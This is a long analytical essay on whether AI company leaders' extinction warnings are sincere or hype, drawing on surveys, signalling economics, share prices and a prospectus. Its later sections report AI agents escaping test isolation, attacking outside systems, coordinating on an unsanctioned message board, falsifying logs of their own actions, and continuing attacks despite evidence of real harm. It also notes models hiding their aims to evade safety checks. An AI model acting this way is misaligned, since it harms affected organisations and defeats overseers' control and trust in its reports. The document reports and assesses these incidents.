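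Kayser-Bril, of the German research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, thinks this happened in Europe. He writes that before 2023, official documents on the risks of AI never mentioned the collapse of society. The pause letter came out while politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and, a few seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. He adds that she then pushed for a weaker AI Act.

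The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 counts against this account, although the order of events is suggestive. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets rules for systems that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. After the original proposal of 2021, lawmakers also added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. The new worry therefore seems to have led them to add rules without removing the old ones. The Commission did propose in November 2025 to delay the rules for high-risk systems, but that was more than two years after von der Leyen's speech, and the Commission's stated reasons were competitiveness and the burden on business.

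Kayser-Bril's other example is Musk's hyperloop, a plan to send passengers in capsules through tubes, which he says Musk promoted to derail a high-speed railway in California. The state kept building the railway, though slowly and at great cost, so the hyperloop was not very effective if Musk meant it as a distraction.

### Testing for distraction in a survey

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harm. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing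 various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter, depending on the experiment.

The catastrophe headlines did have an effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harm:

| Rating of present harms, after catastrophe headlines | Change | Does it hold up after correction for the many tests? |
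|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them, first experiment (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capacity to cause them, third experiment (1 to 5) | +0.12 | No |
| How much they would matter, second experiment (1 to 10) | −0.42 | Just misses the usual standard |
| How much they would matter, third experiment (1 to 10) | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because the team registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few striking results will occur by chance. The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction here, and the third experiment didn't repeat it. Calculating back from the published p-value gives a probable range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the true change in that experiment, which includes a small distraction effect but not one as large as in the second experiment.

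People in every group also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to get the public involved in AI policy, likewise argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised people for long.

But these experiments measure opinions just after people read a few headlines, not the effects of years of such headlines. People could also rate themselves very worried about every risk at once, whereas a legislative committee has a limited number of hearings and a newspaper has one front page. Ng's argument was about regulators' time, so a survey of the public can't test it. Researchers would have to study what committees and newspapers dropped when they took up extinction. Hoes made a more careful claim than the one in her paper's title when she said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic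 Future Scenarios* that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and his co-authors, most of them philosophers, set out the distraction argument in two premises. The first lists four effects of talking about extinction. The second holds that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI causes today. For each effect they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. In brief, they answer as follows:

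| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract from present harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes, funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown, since money can go to both problems |
| Technology executives dominate the debate and push for self-regulation | Partly, but academics and others speak too | Probably not; they already had money and power | It could |
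| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Little evidence | Probably not | Somewhat, if they play down present harm |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | Recent laws suggest not | The veto of SB 1047 suggests not | In principle |

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that there could be some distraction. (One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.)

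Their case is strongest on investment, because the fear of extinction isn't needed to explain why people put money into AI after ChatGPT. It's weaker on politicians. A governor's veto shows that one bill failed, but the legislature had already spent months on it. The last two rows are also out of date. California has since passed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, and the White House hosted an accord on superintelligence in September 2026, so politicians now spend time on future AI. Yet this didn't stop California from addressing a present harm. Weeks after signing SB 53, its governor also signed a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

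As written, the first premise requires all four effects, so refuting any one of them defeats the argument. But a critic like Ng needs only the fourth effect and the claim that regulators' time is limited, and that smaller argument survives. It may hold for some committees in some years but not others, and nobody has yet measured how often it holds.

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, replies to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that compared talk of AI doom to a magician's sleight of hand and urged people to discuss actual risks. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he takes this rate as a crude upper limit for the risk that people should accept from AI that threatens the species. The median researcher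 in the AI Impacts survey gave 5 percent on one wording of the question, which is 500,000 times higher.

Price is right that *Nature* needed much better evidence to dismiss the danger. But a risk can deserve attention and still take attention from something else. His principle supports some effort to prevent extinction, but it doesn't determine how a regulator should divide its time between that and discrimination. Price suggests having the same people work on both, since governments need rules that deal with both anyway.

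### Shared suspicion and opposite policies

Critics on the left and right often describe Anthropic's motives in nearly the same words. Sacks and Karpf both doubt that METR, the group that evaluates Anthropic's models, is independent enough. Karpf argues that if evaluators work beside Anthropic's staff and do similar work for a fifth of the salary, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people who have also invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

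They disagree widely about what should be done. Andreessen wants companies to build as fast as they can, and Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the alarm "is becoming a panic". Karpf wants the government to enforce rules on the industry, because he thinks monitoring doesn't work without the threat of heavy fines. *Statement* (2026), by the digital rights group Fight for the Future, says that people can't trust the executives but should believe their warnings that the technology is dangerous. It asks Congress for strict regulation that neither undermines open-source models nor entrenches the largest companies.

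Sacks and Karpf agree on some things. Sacks wants the courts to hold companies liable for the harm they cause, and Karpf cites Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that the agency could already do much more of this. But they disagree about how much regulation AI needs, and their shared suspicion of Amodei doesn't help settle that question. If AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, strict rules may be worth having even though Anthropic would profit from them, just as closing the bars on Sunday may be good for a town even though bootleggers profit from it.

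## What the warnings cost their authors and what they earn them

People arguing about whether AI's builders use their warnings to sell products or shape laws keep returning to the builders' sincerity, which nobody can observe directly. They can instead observe what the builders give up and gain by warning, and economists and courts both have ways of judging a speaker on that basis.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

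Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't easily check it. Such a message can still be informative. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that how much a listener can learn from it depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's. A hiker who tells you that the bridge ahead is down has no reason to lie, but an executive who is about to sell shares might.

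An act can be more convincing than words if only some people would find it worth doing. Michael Spence made this argument in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using the example of education. Suppose half of workers are worth 1 unit of pay to an employer and half are worth 2, but employers can't tell them apart. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that much education costs the weaker workers y, and costs the stronger ones, who find it easier, half as much. The extra pay is 1, so the weaker workers won't study if y is more than 1, and the stronger ones will if y is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly, even if they learn nothing useful.

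An act isn't credible just because it requires a sacrifice, though people often read the argument that way. If studying were equally hard for both groups, employers would learn nothing from it. A costly signal reveals sincerity only if it is less worthwhile for someone who is pretending. Six weeks without training a new model sets a cynical AI company back about as much as a frightened one. But the frightened company believes it is getting some safety in return, so it may accept a loss that the cynical company would refuse.

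American courts reason similarly about statements against interest. They usually exclude second-hand reports of out-of-court statements. But if the speaker can't testify, a court may admit a remark so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited this exception to the damaging remarks themselves. Police had found cocaine in a man's car, and he admitted his own part while naming somebody else as the owner. The Court held that the exception didn't cover an accusation just because it came with an admission, since mixing in damaging truth can make a lie more convincing.

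One can read Dario Amodei's September essay in the same way. He admitted, against his interest, that Anthropic's own models had caused incidents. But this admission doesn't make his argument that democracies must stay ahead of China any more credible, because making that argument wasn't against his interest.

### A worked example in odds

Suppose you think it is equally likely that an executive does or doesn't believe his own warnings, so the odds that he is sincere are 1 to 1. To update the odds, multiply them by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a sincere executive would do what he did divided by the chance that an insincere one would. All the percentages here are invented:

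| What the executive does | Sincere executives who would do it | Insincere executives who would do it | Ratio | Odds that he is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a warning | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Then does something costly | 30% | 5% | 6 | 7.2 to 1 |
| Or does the same thing when it looks profitable | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 1.44 to 1 |

(In the last two rows, the percentages are of executives who have already given a warning. Otherwise the calculation would count the warning twice.)

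The warning alone raises the probability that an executive is sincere from 50 to only about 55 percent, while the costly act raises it to about 88 percent. If the act looks profitable, more insincere executives will do it too, and the probability reaches only 59 percent. If they would do it as often as sincere ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50 percent.

If an executive expected a delay to ruin the company when he ordered it, the delay is good evidence of his sincerity, even if it then happened to please investors. The next executive's delay is weaker evidence, because he will know that investors may like it.

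### The fall of 14 September

AI shares fell around the world on Monday 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei called for slower development and three other company heads endorsed the idea. Nvidia lost 3.4 percent, and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7 percent in Tokyo, as Choe reports in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026). 第一财经's *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026) reports that AMD, another chip company, lost 4.4 percent and that Nvidia's market value fell by about $177 billion.

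Most of the losses fell on people who hadn't given the warnings, so they are weaker evidence than they seem against the marketing reading, on which warnings make AI companies seem more valuable. Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't yet sold shares to the public, so they had no share price that could fall. SpaceX, which gets part of its business from AI, lost 2 percent after Elon Musk agreed with Amodei. Alphabet, which owns Demis Hassabis's Google DeepMind, was up almost 2 percent that morning, and Microsoft and Meta also rose.

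*Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, who explains that if AI progress slows, the companies that buy chips can stop building data centres and profit from the ones they already have. Nvidia can't do this, because its revenue comes from their spending. A call to slow down can therefore cost a company's suppliers far more than it costs the company. Luria also doubted that the laboratories were really slowing, since none had announced a halt to training.

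Shares in some software companies rose on 14 September, with Intuit up 5.5 percent, Adobe 5.3 percent and Autodesk 7.8 percent. They had fallen earlier because investors feared that AI-powered competitors would take the companies' customers. If the weekend's warnings had mainly convinced investors that AI was more powerful than they had thought, these shares should have fallen further. Investors seem to have concluded instead that AI would improve more slowly, though the rise may also have been an ordinary rebound.

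There was plenty of other news. Oil prices were climbing, and the interest rate on ten-year US government debt briefly reached 5 percent for the first time in nearly three years. Traders saw an 88 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Sam Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably not sell shares until 2027. That delayed a possible windfall for SoftBank, which is enough to explain some of the fall in SoftBank's shares.

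Nvidia's shares had also been falling before Amodei published his essay. 第一财经 reports that they lost 8.3 percent over the five trading days after 4 September. They lost 3.4 points of that on Monday, so they were already down about 5 percent by the weekend. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic during that period, and his warning may have contributed, but investors were already worried that AI shares were too expensive.

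### The rise of 30 November

Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model. The shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, as Nolan reported that morning, and closed up 15.9 percent, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). A critic could say that Anthropic had found a way to profit from acting on its conscience.

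But the price had started to recover before the announcement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) describes the previous trading day, when nobody outside the company had official word of a delay. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, gives Monday's closing price as $106.45 and notes that the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, which attracted bargain hunters. These figures imply a price of about $82.80 before Friday's rise and $91.90 after it, so nearly 40 percent of the two-day gain came before the announcement.

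More than half of Monday's gain came after the market opened. Investors usually react to a public announcement within minutes, so something else may have pushed the price up later in the day. One possible cause is a Reuters report, which 정 mentions, that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Rumours of such a breakthrough had circulated all weekend. Shares in cybersecurity companies also jumped, and Alphabet rose 7.4 percent after an investment bank praised its latest model, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026).

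Even if the delay did raise the price, investors could have liked it for several reasons. They may have thought it would make customers trust Anthropic more, which is how 정 explains the rise. They may have taken it as a sign that the company was far enough ahead to wait six weeks, or hoped that it would prevent stricter laws. Only some of these reasons have anything to do with fear making AI look powerful.

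### What an event study needs

Economists use event studies to separate the effect of one announcement from everything else that moves a share price. The usual steps are:

1. Find the exact time at which investors learned the news.
2. Use a long run of earlier trading days, often more than a hundred, to estimate how the share normally moves with the market.
3. Subtract the movement this predicts from the actual one. The difference is called the abnormal return.
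4. Compare the abnormal return with the share's usual daily ups and downs.
5. Repeat for many similar announcements, so that unrelated news tends to cancel out.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that Nvidia normally moves 1.8 percent for each 1 percent move in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The index fell about 0.5 percent on 14 September, so Nvidia's expected fall was about 0.9 percent. Its abnormal return, the difference between its actual and expected returns, is then about −2.5 percent. If such predictions are typically off by 2 percent a day, a gap at least this large occurs on roughly one day in five. The falls at AMD and other chipmakers add less evidence than they seem to, because chipmakers' shares usually rise and fall together.

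An event study of Anthropic's delay would fail at step 2. The shares had traded on only six days before 30 November, and rose 11 percent on the last of them. Nobody can estimate how the shares move on a normal day from that history, and there won't be a hundred trading days of data until the spring of 2027.

A better test would use Alphabet and Microsoft, which have long trading histories. It would measure how their share prices moved on the day of each prominent warning since 2023, leaving out days with other major AI news. It would also separate warnings that came with a proposal to slow down from those that didn't, because the two kinds may move prices in opposite directions. Until someone runs that test, the two days in 2026 are weak evidence for or against the claim that the warnings are marketing.

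### What the share prospectus is worth

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. It devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, as Ortutay notes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, puts Anthropic's risk section at about 30 percent of the text.

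ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full the sentence about existential risk, which is more cautious than the headlines suggested. Anthropic wrote only that people inside and outside the company had raised this concern, and only about advanced AI without appropriate safeguards. Evan Hubinger had been much blunter in September.

Under American law, omitting such a sentence is riskier for a company than including it. A company selling shares to the public has to tell investors about the main risks. If the prospectus misleads people because it leaves out an important fact, buyers can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

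Anthropic raised $81 billion in the sale, according to an AP report on the training delay. At $83 each, that is just under a billion shares. If its agents caused a disaster, the price fell to $53, and a court found that the company had hidden the danger, buyers could claim up to $30 a share, or about $29 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause. Amodei had been publishing essays about the danger for months, so the buyers' lawyers could easily have shown that he knew about it.

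A company whose chief executive has talked about catastrophe will therefore mention catastrophe in its prospectus whether or not he meant it, so the ratio from the worked example is very close to 1. The length of the warning adds little evidence, since lawyers have much more reason to add pages than to remove them.

The choice of risks also suggests that Anthropic wrote the section with shareholders in mind. Chakravorti, who keeps a register of 103 AI risks, complains that harms appear in the prospectus only as possible costs to Anthropic. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions workers losing their skills. These gaps would be strange in a warning to the public, but they make sense in a document meant to tell investors how they might lose money.

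Some of the narrower disclosures are more interesting than the sentence about extinction. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). A competitor could use that to win over worried customers. The law may have required these admissions too, but they describe a problem with Anthropic's own product, which a company would have no reason to invent.

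Anthropic also told investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". This legal risk is real, though it comes from the essays and posts rather than the prospectus. If a Claude agent wiped a hospital's records, the hospital's lawyers could quote Amodei to argue that Anthropic had known its models might do such things. No law required him to write those essays, so they are better evidence of what he believes than the same words in a prospectus. But they are far from conclusive because, as Ortutay points out, Anthropic uses its concern for safety to attract business customers.

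### People who gave up their shares

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. The company's exit papers would have barred him from criticising it. He refused to sign them, although he understood that he would lose his vested shares, which were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed the terms that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares.

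That later promise doesn't weaken the signal, because Kokotajlo expected to lose the money when he made his choice. His refusal freed him to become a well-known critic and forecaster, and someone who wanted that career might have paid something for it. But $1.7 million is a lot to pay for a job that usually earns less than the one he left. The choice also meets Spence's condition, because someone who thought OpenAI was behaving well would have had little use for the right to criticize it.

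Coxon also gave up his equity when he left Anthropic, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). He resigned about ten weeks before the shares began trading, when an employee who cared mainly about money had an obvious reason to stay a little longer. He told Axios that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Because he left the industry, he also gave up whatever OpenAI or another competitor would have paid him. Jan Leike gave up less when he left OpenAI for Anthropic, although he still lost his position and went through a good deal of trouble.

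These departures are strong evidence about the people who left, but much weaker evidence about the people who stayed. If anything, they are a reason to be a little more doubtful of executives who say they share the fear but keep their equity. Resignations also don't show how common the fear is, because thousands of people have worked at the leading laboratories, and those who think the danger is nonsense have no reason to make a public sacrifice to prove it.

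### Trouble with the government

Anthropic has suffered politically for some of its positions, but mostly not for talking about extinction. Nolan's article on the prospectus describes how the company refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, then designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

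The military contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, which Anthropic could afford to lose. The designation was more serious, because it could frighten off companies that do business with the military. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

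The refusal shows that Anthropic will risk a lot of business to keep a rule about how people use its models. It's weaker evidence that the company's leaders expect AI to escape control, since a company could object to surveillance and killer robots without believing that. The dispute also brought in customers, and within days of Trump's order Claude was the most popular free iPhone app in the United States. Anthropic could hardly have counted on that when it refused, but other companies now know that defying this government can be good publicity.

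The September warnings annoyed the president. He wrote of "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and told a conference that the idea of robots taking over the world was "a hoax", as The News International reported in *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). But two weeks later Amodei took questions beside him at the White House. So far, refusing the government something it wanted has harmed Anthropic much more than predicting a catastrophe.

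### What the public thinks

AI is unpopular in the United States. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 46 percent of registered voters viewed AI negatively and 26 percent positively. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, cites an August analysis by the Pew Research Center on young adults' growing wariness of AI and their worry that it will take jobs. Also in August, Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay on AI's promise, in which he called it surprising that so many of the people developing AI were "filled with doom".

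Zuckerberg evidently thinks other people's warnings are hurting his business. He may be right, but the polls don't show it. Extinction comes last among the public's worries about AI, and Wilkins blames the anger at AI on data centres and a flood of low-quality AI content. Amodei has warned about jobs too, so he may have added to people's worry about them, but people can also worry because their employer has bought an AI system.

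Polls about AI in general also can't show how much a warning harms the person who gives it. If Amodei's warnings put people off AI, the damage is spread over the whole industry, including companies like Meta whose leaders reject them. A company with a fifth of the market might bear about a fifth of the loss, but it would keep all the benefit if customers came to see it as the responsible one. To measure this, pollsters would have to ask about each company separately, before and after a warning. An insincere executive would presumably warn more readily when competitors bear most of the loss, which is another reason not to treat the industry's unpopularity as proof that a warning is sincere.

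### Which acts reveal the most

This ranking is a judgement of how much each act reveals about what a builder believes, from most to least.

| Act | What it cost or risked | What limits it as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, Coxon's exit | Their shares, and in Coxon's case a career in AI | They are evidence about two people, not their employers |
| Anthropic's admission of outside evaluators | Unwelcome findings by people with inside access | Anthropic invited them and can set terms |
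| Anthropic's refusal of the military's terms | Government business and some private customers | The dispute was about weapons and surveillance |
| The six-week training delay | Time, in a close race | Some research continued, and the shares rose |
| Amodei's and Hubinger's admissions about Anthropic | Material for lawsuits and rivals | Candour can also win trust |
| The endorsements of slower development on 12 September | Very little | They included no date or amount |
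| Signing the extinction-risk statement | Almost nothing | It committed nobody to anything |
| The extinction sentence in the prospectus | Less than leaving it out | The law gave Anthropic a strong reason to include it |

The use of outside evaluators is stronger evidence of sincerity than the delay because it comes closer to meeting Spence's condition. A delay costs sincere and insincere companies about the same, but an insincere company has more to lose from inspection. If Anthropic's staff privately dismissed the danger, outsiders who worked beside them for months would probably notice. The strength of this evidence depends on how free the evaluators are to publish what they find.

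The delay could still rank higher in the table if Amodei extends it in January. In November he acted after the share sale had closed, when the price was already recovering. If a competitor releases a much better model this winter and Anthropic's shares are falling, an extension would be far harder to explain as marketing than the original six-week delay was.

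## Whether the claims of dangerous capability were exaggerated

Knowing that a builder is sincere doesn't tell us whether he is right. A warning is hype when it goes further than the facts do, and several of the builders' warnings are now old enough to check. They make three kinds of claim, often in the same essay:

- Capability now: an existing model can already do something dangerous.
- Capability soon: models will be able to do it within some number of months or years.
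- Loss of control: people will be unable to stop or correct AI systems, and may die out as a result.

### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in the same style. It published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It admitted that it wasn't sure about this decision and that other researchers could build the same thing. Dario Amodei and five others wrote the paper that introduced the model.

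Two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy that August, using about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". When Cornell researchers asked people to rate how credible the model's texts were, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest version, released in August, scored 6.72. Holding back the full model from August to November therefore protected people from very little.

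The staged release of GPT-2 might explain why nobody found much misuse in 2019, but not why that remained true in later years, when anyone could download the full model. OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2 but right about what people would do with better models. By 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had identified more than 1,200 sites filled with AI-written articles.

### Half of entry-level office jobs

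In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Fortune (2026) explains that he had allowed for some delay, because he expects human-level AI to take a while to spread through the economy.

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. More than 70 million Americans have managerial, professional or office jobs, so the gap is about 2 percent. If half of entry-level jobs were to disappear at a steady pace over five years, about 15 percent would be gone by now.

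But the average could hide a larger loss among beginners, because the researchers found that the gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. If a fifth of these jobs are entry-level and the whole gap fell on them, entry-level employment would be about 11 percent below trend. Stanford economists had already found signs of such a loss in 2025. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations.

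Neither finding shows that AI was the cause. White-collar employment began to fall in April 2023, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were undoing their pandemic hiring. The fall began two years before Amodei's forecast, so he can't claim all of it as a success. The forecast runs until May 2030, and so far the losses are in the direction he predicted but probably much smaller than he suggested.

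Early in 2025 he predicted that AI would write up to 90 percent of software code within six to nine months. Fortune found that this had largely come true at Anthropic, and judged him better at forecasting what models can do than how they will affect the world.

### Mythos and the search for software flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and to people who maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

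Outsiders confirmed much of this. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, gave Mythos Preview a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed all the steps in three of its ten attempts, and was the first model to do so. The simulation had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected bank. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that the model had found.

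The security start-up AISLE objected that Mythos wasn't so special. AISLE gave small, cheap models the relevant pieces of code, and they spotted several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. This is a fair reason to doubt that only Mythos could find such flaws, but finding a flaw in a short passage of code is much easier than finding one in a whole operating system. If AISLE is right, the danger was more widespread than Anthropic said, and restricting Mythos did less to contain it.

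By October other companies' models were finding serious flaws too. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation limited access to their sites while engineers made repairs. Five days after the emergency fixes came out, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

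So Anthropic was right that the model could find dangerous flaws. It is harder to say whether releasing it would have caused a wave of attacks, because Anthropic restricted access to prevent one. In June Amodei went further and wrote that Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of national strategic consequence. The evidence supports this for cybersecurity. He also expected biological risks to follow soon, and serious risks from AI acting on its own soon after that, but Mythos does not prove either prediction.

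Anthropic has sometimes played a discovery down. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, notes that after the November rumours about Anthropic's work on encryption, the company published its paper and explained that the discovery had no real-world consequences.

### Models that broke into real systems

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies admitted that their models had entered outsiders' systems during tests. In the largest case, the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the agents found an unknown flaw in the system that isolated them and used it to reach the internet.

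Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They counted roughly 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face. People had believed that one or two carried it out, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had never meant them to have. Some also falsified parts of the record of their own actions.

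After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it announced on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. In all four, a testing partner had left the internet connected by mistake, though the instructions told Claude that it had no access. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta's and Google's models had also entered real companies' systems.

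In the worst of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key from one of them to get into a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.

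Anthropic first blamed these incidents mostly on operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue its task.

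Some analysts suspected Anthropic of seeking publicity. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes one who joked that Anthropic was boasting of beating OpenAI by three break-ins to one. But Anthropic chose the milder explanation first, which would be a strange way to seek publicity. A government laboratory, the AI Security Institute, saw similar behaviour and found that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

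Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos makes a better objection in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. He argues that the incidents show failed containment more than a new kind of attacker, and that familiar security practices still decide the outcome. He is largely right about Anthropic's incidents, because the test was already connected to the internet and no breakout was needed. His argument is weaker for OpenAI's, because the agents made their own way out. Poor containment also can't explain why Mythos 5 went on attacking once it was online.

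These incidents bear out the claim that current models can break into real systems. They also count against a more comforting claim by a builder. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", though he was very worried about future ones. Anthropic's pre-release testing had not revealed misalignment this serious.

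### The swarm that might take over the internet

In September, Amodei warned that a swarm might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months. That means between March and September 2027, so events so far can't show that he was wrong.

Amodei was describing an attack far larger than any in the past. NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, did more than $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. Amodei's hundreds of billions would be at least twenty times that. Even an attack much less severe than the one he described would be far more severe than the one on Hugging Face.

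Some evidence suggests that models are improving quickly enough to take the worry seriously. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR thought the model was a roughly normal step up from its predecessors and probably still couldn't reliably do several weeks of frontier research by itself. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were rising fast and getting harder to measure. But neither evaluation measured the ability to control millions of stolen computers, which is a different skill from writing AI research code.

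A year without a disaster wouldn't settle the matter either. Amodei wrote about what a swarm could do if it were as badly aligned as OpenAI's, so companies might prevent the disaster by improving alignment or containment. It would be fairer to have outside evaluators test in September 2027 whether the best agents could spread through a large, realistic copy of the internet and resist removal. If the agents fell far short, his timetable was wrong, even if he had good reasons for caution.

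### METR's judgement of the risk

Anthropic rates the danger from its existing models much lower than a reader of its warnings might expect. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating of such risks to "low", but noted that the evidence might still support "very low".

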